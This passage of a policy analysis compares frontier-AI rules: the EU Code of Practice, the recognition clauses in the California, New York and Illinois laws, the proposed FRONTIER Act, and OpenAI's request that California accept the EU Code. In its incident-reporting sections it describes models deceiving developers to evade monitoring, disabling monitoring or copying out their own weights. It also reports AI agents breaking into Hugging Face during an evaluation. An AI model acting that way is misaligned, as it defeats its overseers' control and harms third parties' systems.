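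The certificate also covers the organization, not a particular product. It might show that a company reviews the accuracy of its face recognition software every month, but not that the software is accurate. EN 18286 has a similar limit, since it covers the quality management system but not the Act's separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An ISO certificate still has some value as evidence, because a provider can reuse the documents behind it and a notified body can read them. The provider still has to fill the gaps and prove compliance itself.

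### The separate route for frontier models

Article 39 doesn't extend to frontier models, because notified bodies have no role in assessing them. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI system meets the technical requirements for such systems. A system is a product people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The general-purpose model inside it may also run in thousands of other products. The model's developer has separate duties, and the AI Office directly supervises compliance with them.

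Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet these duties by relying on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonized standard (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Those that follow neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models as of October 2026. Developers must therefore choose between the EU Code and an alternative of their own.

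The Omnibus left the Code's limited legal weight unchanged, but it removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

### Using foreign evidence without a treaty

Article 55 does not require alternative means of compliance to be European. A developer that had not signed the Code could send the AI Office its Californian frontier AI framework, an American evaluator's report and CAISI's results on cyberattacks. The AI Office could accept the results as evidence that the developer had evaluated its model, and the framework as a description of its safeguards. It could then ask for separate evidence to fill any gaps, as Singapore and Japan do with device labels. Signatories could also submit foreign test results if the tests meet the Code's terms.

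The AI Office has less freedom to accept foreign rules. Article 55 has no equivalence clause like California's provision on federal incident reporting, so complying with Californian law cannot excuse a developer from the European duties. At most, the AI Office could find that the steps a developer took for California also satisfied European law. It would have to decide this separately for each developer, and a later change in Californian law would not change what the EU required.

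As with an equivalence decision, developers would have less certainty than under a treaty. They would not know in advance which foreign tests would count, and the AI Office might treat similar evidence from different companies differently. Outsiders might struggle to notice this inconsistency, because Article 55 protects the confidentiality of the information developers submit, including trade secrets. The AI Office could reduce these problems by publishing criteria for foreign evidence. If the criteria required access to the full test record, some results from classified American testing would probably not meet them.

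The AI Office can also check foreign results. In 2026, the European Commission adopted rules that build on its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and request access to a model, including its source code. The Act requires these experts to have expertise and be independent of AI developers, but it doesn't require European nationality, so an American or British evaluator might qualify without any recognition agreement. The evaluator would work for the Commission, which could set the questions and see the evidence.

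The Commission has begun to press developers for information directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. If the office remains short of technical staff, it may accept foreign results because it cannot repeat the tests. Article 55 sets no minimum for how closely the office must check those results.

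## US state laws that accept federal rules

The AI Office can weigh foreign evidence case by case, but EU law gives it no way to accept a foreign rule for frontier models. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow an approved rule in place of certain state duties, but only if the rule is federal. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have approved one, and no federal measure in force seems to qualify. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, comes closest, but it would displace the state duties.

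### How California and New York would accept a federal rule

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. These include a catastrophe that a model helped cause, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Section 22757.13(h) of the state's code, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

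If the US Department of Commerce issued a reporting rule and California designated it, a developer could use the rule by declaring its intent to do so to the Office of Emergency Services under subdivision (i). Its reports to Commerce would then also satisfy California's reporting requirement. If the developer failed to report an incident to Commerce, it would violate both the federal rule and California's law, and the state's Attorney General could seek penalties. The developer could return to state reporting by revoking its declaration.

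Guidance documents qualify for recognition, so a state could make a federal rule stronger by recognizing it. Federal guidance is not normally binding, but a developer that had declared it would follow designated guidance could face state penalties for departing from it.

The clause does not define how close a federal rule must be to a state's law to count as "substantially equivalent". The office would presumably compare which incidents each rule covers, which developers must report them, and how soon. Each state compares the federal rule with its own law, so the same rule could qualify in one state but not another. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but not the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

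New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Subdivisions 8 and 9 follow California's wording closely, including the penalty for breaking the federal rule. The main addition requires developers who comply through the federal rule to send New York a copy of each federal incident report when they file the original.

In both states, the federal rule would replace only the state's incident reporting requirements. A large developer would still have to publish its framework and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

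### The wider clause in Illinois

Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets compliance with a designated federal rule replace more duties. These include the duties on the developer's framework and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. The state treats a developer that follows such a rule as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal standards.

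| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency's role | May designate a federal rule by regulation | May designate a federal rule by regulation | Must designate a qualifying rule on its website |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, approach to catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the act that the federal rule covers |
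| Copies of federal incident reports | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the rule stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

The Illinois clause is also harder to use, because a single federal document has to meet all the conditions. If Commerce adopted an incident-reporting rule without an audit requirement, Illinois could not accept it even for incident reports. The state agency's duty to designate therefore has no effect until the federal government requires audits.

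Two parts of the Illinois act could cause disputes. Large developers must pay a fee and file an annual disclosure statement covering matters such as ownership. The words "to the extent" suggest that a federal rule without a similar filing would not excuse them, but the act does not say so directly. It is also unclear what happens when a federal rule stops qualifying. California and New York end a developer's protection when they revoke the rule's designation. The Illinois act mentions only revocation by the developer, so a developer might argue that it could keep using a federal rule that the state no longer considered good enough.

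All three clauses cover only federal documents. California could not designate the EU Code or a British rule under its clause, and New York could not designate California's law. Either state would need new legislation to do so, even if the other jurisdiction's rule were stricter than any federal one.

### What a state would no longer see

Suppose a developer finds that one of its models has been deceiving it to avoid monitoring. Under California's ordinary rule, the developer reports this to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer had switched to a designated federal rule, only the federal agency might receive the report. That agency could share the report with California, and a member of the public could alert the state, but California's clause doesn't guarantee either.

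The state would then have less information for its own emergency planning. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which would omit any it never heard about. Enforcement would also be harder because, before California could penalize a developer for failing to report to the federal agency, it would have to learn that an incident had happened and that the agency had received no report.

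The federal rule could also replace California's separate duty to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Before designating a rule, the office would need to check that urgent warnings would still reach people who can act on them locally.

Requiring copies, as New York does, avoids most of these losses and adds little work for developers, who only have to send an existing document to a second address. The copies cover only what the federal rule covers, so New York would not learn about incidents that the rule left out. New York's agency may share reports with other government bodies, so California could ask it for information that California doesn't receive under its own law, but adding New York's requirement to California's law would be simpler.

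### Federal measures that might qualify

In September 2026, Morrison Foerster treated the designation of federal rules as a step the states had not yet taken. Each of the three main federal measures on frontier AI contains little that the states could designate.

CAISI's testing agreements do not meet the first condition in any state because they set no general standard for reporting incidents. A state might count such testing as a way to detect catastrophic risk, but that would satisfy only the condition about purpose.

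President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the same problem. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models its voluntary early-access framework covers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. A state could perhaps treat a published framework as guidance, but early access helps the government find dangers before a release, whereas the state clauses concern reports of incidents that have already happened. The order also gives no specifics on safety testing, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out, so a state would struggle to compare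 it with its own law.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities also overlaps with state law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed it in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.

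Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and had set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

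These audits could eventually resemble the ones Illinois requires. But the published principles do not include a standard for reporting incidents to the government, which all three clauses require. A set of company promises is also unlikely to count as a federal "guidance document", even with the president's signature. A federal agency could solve both problems by turning the control standards into official guidance and adding a standard for incident reporting. A state that designated the guidance could then enforce it against any developer that had opted in.

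### How the FRONTIER Act compares

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create binding federal duties much closer to those in the state laws. Developers of frontier models would publish reports on new models and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed it. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

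The bill's incident rule is stricter than the one in Illinois. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to Commerce even if nobody was hurt, while Illinois requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same difference applies when a developer loses control of a model. The bill's 72-hour deadline matches those in New York and Illinois, so its incident rule should satisfy all three clauses.

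The bill is less certain to meet Illinois's audit condition because it defines a large developer differently. Illinois's definition covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill's covers those that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that trains a frontier model, takes in $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI development would need an annual audit in Illinois but not under the bill, since its three-year AI spending would be $900 million. Illinois might still accept the federal rule for other developers and hold this company to the state requirement.

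Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

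*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer. At the end of that month, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The House appears not to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

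### Recognition compared with preemption

The recognition clauses let each state decide whether to accept a federal rule. The Trump administration has instead pursued preemption, which would remove that choice. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to preempt state AI laws. A president cannot displace a state law by objecting to it, so the policy depends on courts, agencies with the necessary legal authority, or Congress.

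If California designated a federal reporting standard as an alternative to its own, developers could choose which to follow, and the state could punish breaches of either. If the federal standard instead preempted California's reporting duty, developers could follow only the federal standard, and California could enforce it only if federal law allowed this.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The bill doesn't define "new", so a state might argue that the word spares older laws, or that a clause accepting a federal rule adds no obligation. However, the sponsors'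 summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace.

If the federal rule that best meets the "substantially equivalent" test came with a ban on the state duty it was meant to replace, the state clauses that accept federal rules would have no purpose. A developer has a reason to opt into a federal rule under state law only if it would otherwise have to meet a state duty.

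The bill would still give states more information than California's recognition clause does. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to Commerce, whereas California's clause does not guarantee the state any reports. So, depending on their terms, preemption can give a state more information than recognition. But the opt-in would require federal regulations, which the bill allows Commerce to write but does not clearly oblige it to write. State attorneys general could also sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, though a federal lawsuit would pause or block a state's suit over the same violations.

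Recognition gives states a stronger position than preemption does if the federal rule later weakens. The bill lets Commerce raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If Commerce raised the computing threshold tenfold and several developers stopped reporting, California's recognition clause would require the state to decide whether the federal rule was still substantially equivalent and to withdraw recognition if it wasn't. Those developers would then have to report to the state again. Under preemption, California could only ask Commerce or Congress to reverse the change.

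A time limit would be a compromise between the two. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could then have judged the federal system by its record and legislated again if it had failed. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no end date and does not make its ban on state rules depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down those duties, states might therefore have to litigate before they could enforce their own rules.

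The recognition clauses may also help the states in court. A federal law can preempt state law expressly, as section 9 would, or by implication, if the state law conflicts with the federal one or obstructs its purpose. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses weaken the case for implied preemption, because a developer could comply with state law by following the federal rule. This argument is persuasive only if the state agency designates the federal rule. A state that refused to accept a plainly equivalent federal standard would have a much weaker defense. The clauses would not protect a state law from express preemption.

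### One national rule or a state minimum

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer offers the same model in every state, so a strict rule in California affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. A single agency that received every incident report could also notice patterns that no state would see alone, and could compare the reports with classified information.

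A federal law could also create powers that the state laws lack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. The developer could request a hearing and later challenge a final order in court.

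Recognition alone would not produce the same uniformity, because each state would decide separately whether to accept the federal rule. A developer that opted in everywhere and then missed one federal report could face a federal penalty and three state penalties. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its rules on lawsuits prevent the federal government and the states from pursuing the same violation at the same time.

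The three current state laws largely match, which limits the burden of complying with all of them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, they differ mainly in agencies, audits and whistleblower protections. A developer therefore faces extra filings and some extra duties, but not three conflicting systems. The argument for uniformity would become stronger if more states passed laws that departed from the common template.

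The case for keeping state law as a minimum rests partly on the federal government's failure to legislate. Springfield Business Journal reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. The Joint Commitment that followed has no enforcement mechanism. If Congress had already barred state rules without replacing them, most of what remained would be developers' promises and voluntary testing. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, judges that even the Illinois law is broader and more burdensome than the administration appears to want from states, which suggests that a federal replacement that followed the administration's wishes would be weaker.

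State enforcement is also a safeguard if a federal law exists but the responsible agency neglects it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge. The attorney general of California or New York does not answer to the federal administration and could pursue a case that federal officials had dropped. The bill preserves some of this protection through its opt-in, as long as the Commerce Department sets it up.

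On balance, the case for a national rule is strong, but Congress could achieve most of its benefits without abolishing the state minimum. It could create the federal incident rule, the licensed verifiers and the emergency power while leaving states free to enforce duties at least as strict as today's. States could then use their recognition clauses to accept federal reports, with copies sent to the state as in New York, so developers would file only once. Congress could copy the FRONTIER Act's limits on overlapping lawsuits to prevent repeated penalties. States could still add stricter duties, so developers would not be guaranteed completely uniform rules. But if the federal rule later weakened, the states would already have the laws and agencies to replace it.

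## OpenAI's proposal to count the EU Code as compliance in California

The recognition clauses that states have enacted accept only federal rules. In August 2025, while California was still debating its law, OpenAI asked the state to go much further and treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt the proposal. Both sets of rules are now in force, so comparing them duty by duty shows what recognition would have changed. The Code is stricter than California's law on testing and security, but it gives Californians less information and fewer rights.

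### What OpenAI asked for

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed that California consider developers compliant with its requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Developers that had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency would also be considered compliant. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

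Lehane's first argument was that the Code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of state rules.

Lehane's second reason was that national bodies could carry out safety reviews that a state "simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

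Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with only the narrow clause on federal incident rules. Legislators had already lightened the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a critique of OpenAI's letter in an online newsletter, argued that these changes made the company's complaints about the burden largely obsolete.

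The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the law that the state enacted in July 2026, contains a similar idea. It would protect qualifying developers from liability for catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Recognition would then affect victims as well as regulators, because people harmed by a model could lose a claim for damages. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar rules, which none of the three enacted laws does.

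### Why signing is not complying

Critics replied that signing the Code is only a promise to follow it. If a developer signed and then released a model without the outside evaluation the Code required, California would still consider it compliant under the letter's wording. The AI Office could act, but California's Attorney General could not enforce the state's frontier AI law against the developer. California's clause on federal rules avoids this problem because a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

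A developer's signature on the Code might not cover the model Californians use. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and a developer could release a model in the United States months before releasing it in Europe, or never release it there. So California would need to require the developer to follow the Code for every model it offers in the state.

The federal alternative would have replaced even less of SB 53, because a voluntary CAISI agreement doesn't require the company to publish a framework, report incidents to a state or protect employees who raise concerns. As nomadsvagabonds pointed out, CAISI's evaluations also need not be public, and California cannot enforce them. A developer that had such an agreement but hadn't signed the Code could have avoided nearly all of SB 53's requirements.

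The letter described its proposal as harmonization, but it was a request for California to recognize foreign rules without checking whether developers followed them.

Lehane's argument about capacity is strongest for tests that depend on secret information, such as details of biological weapons. But under SB 53, California's role is to receive documents and incident reports and to sue companies that break the rules. A state can do all of this, and none of it involves testing models. If California wanted expert test results, it could accept them from a national body and keep its own law.

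The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the staff of the EU's AI Office but said that it needed many more of them. Their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, endorsed a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. If the office is short of staff, a state that relies on it may get less enforcement than it expects.

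### Which models and risks the rules cover

In the May 2026 count, roughly eighteen models exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and three exceeded California's threshold of 10^26. The Code's chairs had assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make exemptions easier.

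The difference in thresholds would cause little trouble if California accepted the Code, because any model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the EU accepted compliance with California's law, however, it would have to limit recognition to models above 10^26 FLOP.

California also distinguishes developers by revenue. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP but earned less than $500 million a year would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but would not need a framework. Under the Code, smaller companies can simplify some of their reporting but are still expected to have a framework.

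The EU Code and California's law both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation and requires signatories to look for other systemic risks their models could create. California's law has a fixed list, and counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. CSIS notes that the European approach also includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. If the EU accepted compliance with California's law in place of the Code, it would lose its assessments of these wider risks.

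In the other direction, California would lose very little. Its list includes crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which the Code doesn't list separately. A signatory would probably examine much of this behavior under loss of control or when looking for other risks, but California could name these crimes in a recognition clause to make sure they are covered.

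### What regulators and the public can read

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), relies heavily on publication. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

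Under the Code, the fuller documents go to the AI Office. A signatory must give the office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it releases a model, it must also submit a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how it ran and scored its evaluations. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check some of the evidence. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version in the meantime.

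The Code entitles the public to less than California law does. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can omit them if its models meet the Code's test for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Researchers and journalists in California could lose documents that state law guarantees them if the state accepted the Code instead. If the EU accepted California's law, the AI Office would lose the unredacted evidence and have to work from public summaries.

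California and the EU also differ on models that companies use only internally. California requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, California could learn about the risks during that time.

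Under the EU Code, the AI Office might not learn how a company is using a model it has not released. The Code tells signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including while they develop and use it, but they owe a full model report only when the model goes on the market. They normally update the reports on their most capable released models every six months, and must describe their plans for developing those models further. These reports could mention an unreleased successor, but they do not replace regular summaries of how the company is using it.

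### External evaluation and the Illinois audit

The Code is much stricter about outside testing than California's law. It exempts only companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release, enough computing power and staff, and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards.

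A signatory also may not retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow the Code's conditions. The signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

A company could comply with California's law by disclosing that no outside party had tested its model. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough. California would gain outside testing if it accepted actual adherence to the Code, but the EU could lose that testing entirely if it accepted compliance with California's law.

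The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 covers the state's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal use. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site.

The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact protected information. A company that fails to obtain an audit faces the same penalties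 as one that fails to report an incident.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, but they can do this themselves. If Illinois accepted the Code in place of its own law, it would lose the independent check that its law requires.

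The AI Office could use an Illinois audit as evidence that a company had followed its own framework, but would still need to judge whether the framework was good enough.

### Protection of model weights

California requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The company must do what it has described, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer with weak security could comply by describing its measures accurately and following them.

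The Code requires each signatory to adopt a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defenses should stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders and a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The Code counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider threat.

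Signatories to the EU Code must adopt its listed security measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. This duty does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Because the Code requires specific protection, California could accept compliance with it at little risk to model weights. If the EU accepted compliance with California's duty in return, it would give up a minimum level of security.

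### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 lets a safety researcher sue a developer that fires them after they warn California's Attorney General that the company is creating a catastrophic danger. The researcher's job must include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher must first show that the warning probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. A court can order temporary relief and award attorney's fees.

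The law also requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has similar protections for employees, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

The Code lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, but the San Francisco researcher could not enforce it in court. EU whistleblower law can protect employees who work under European contracts, but many frontier developers do most of their research in California. If the state treated signing the Code as compliance with all of SB 53, the researcher could lose protection at the company where it was most useful.

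The EU's maximum fines are far larger than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the penalty section applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois also cap fines at $1 million for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for later ones.

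A large potential fine helps California only if the Commission imposes it, and the Commission might reasonably concentrate on breaches that affected Europeans. California's Attorney General can bring a case without waiting for the Commission, although a $1 million penalty may do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

### Incident definitions and deadlines

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

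- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behavior.

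California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. All three states also require a separate warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

The Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

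Neither the Code nor the state laws are stricter in every case. If a model contributed to a death, the Code's ten-day reporting deadline would be shorter than California's ordinary deadline but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Code also doesn't require a 24-hour warning to local police. But it covers serious harm to health, property and the environment that falls far below California's threshold for catastrophe.

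The Code has a gap in its reporting rules for deception by models. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring but caused no harm or security breach, the developer might have to report it in California, New York and Illinois. Under the Code, it might count only as a "near miss", which could require the developer to update its model report, but not within a fixed number of days.

### If someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt

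Suppose that in February 2027 hackers copy the weights of a frontier model from a developer that has signed the Code. The developer finds the breach the next day. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign yet that the hackers have used the model.

| Jurisdiction | Must the developer report the theft? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Yes, on the most natural reading | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 5 days |
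| California | No | Office of Emergency Services, if someone were hurt | 15 days |
| New York | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services, if someone were hurt | 72 hours |
| Illinois | No | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, if someone were hurt | 72 hours |

It is slightly uncertain whether EU rules require a company to report stolen weights. The Code expressly includes them among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days. But its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of duties to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company might argue that copying the weights had caused none of these results.

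That argument is weak. The Code names this kind of theft and says its terms should be interpreted in light of their purpose. It would make little sense if the five-day deadline never applied. The theft might also count as serious harm to property. A developer that has not signed the Code would have a stronger argument, because it would be subject only to the Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

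In the three states, the theft of the model alone would not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition requires death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify, so it would not cover the theft even if the hackers threatened to use the model in an attack. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might still require notice if the hackers had taken other files.

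California's whistleblower provisions define critical safety incidents more broadly than its reporting rules do, so they cover thefts of model weights that lead to property loss. The broader definition affects which employees the law protects, but it doesn't require companies to report those thefts.

If the model had deceived the developer's monitoring to copy out its own weights, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, all three states would require a report even though nobody was hurt. The company would also have to tell the AI Office.

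If the hackers later removed the model's safeguards and used it in an attack that injured someone, the state deadlines would begin once the company learned of the connection or, in New York and Illinois, had good reason to believe there was one. State officials might not hear of the theft until after the injury, while the AI Office could have known for months. In that time, the office could have asked other developers to check for similar intrusions.

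California would therefore benefit from adopting the Code's definition, but not from the proposal in OpenAI's letter, under which only the AI Office in Brussels would have received the report. The AI Office must keep information from developers confidential, so California could not count on getting a copy from it and would need to require one from the developer. Congress could make this kind of theft reportable to the Department of Commerce nationwide by passing the FRONTIER Act.

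### What authorities asked after the July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. That November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a news report relayed by Uuk. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

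These questions don't show whether OpenAI had already reported the break-in on time, and outsiders usually cannot check because incident reports to the AI Office and to California are confidential. But the legal definitions suggest that the reporting duties differed. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory would have five days to report a serious break-in by its model. In California, a break-in that caused no injuries or catastrophic damage would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

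The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state was able to bring the case based on its own judgment of what had happened. The Commission had asked about effects in the EU, as a European authority naturally would, but the answers may contain little information about effects in California.

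The incident also shows that signing the Code is poor evidence of safety, since OpenAI had signed it about a year earlier. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups argued that the Code's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines or removal from the market if necessary. A state that accepted the Code would depend on the same verification.

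### Which duties would survive recognition

The table assumes that California would accept adherence to the Code as compliance, but not a signature alone. It includes the Illinois audit because Illinois could also have to decide whether to count the Code as compliance.

| State duty | Result of accepting the Code | Reason or clause needed |
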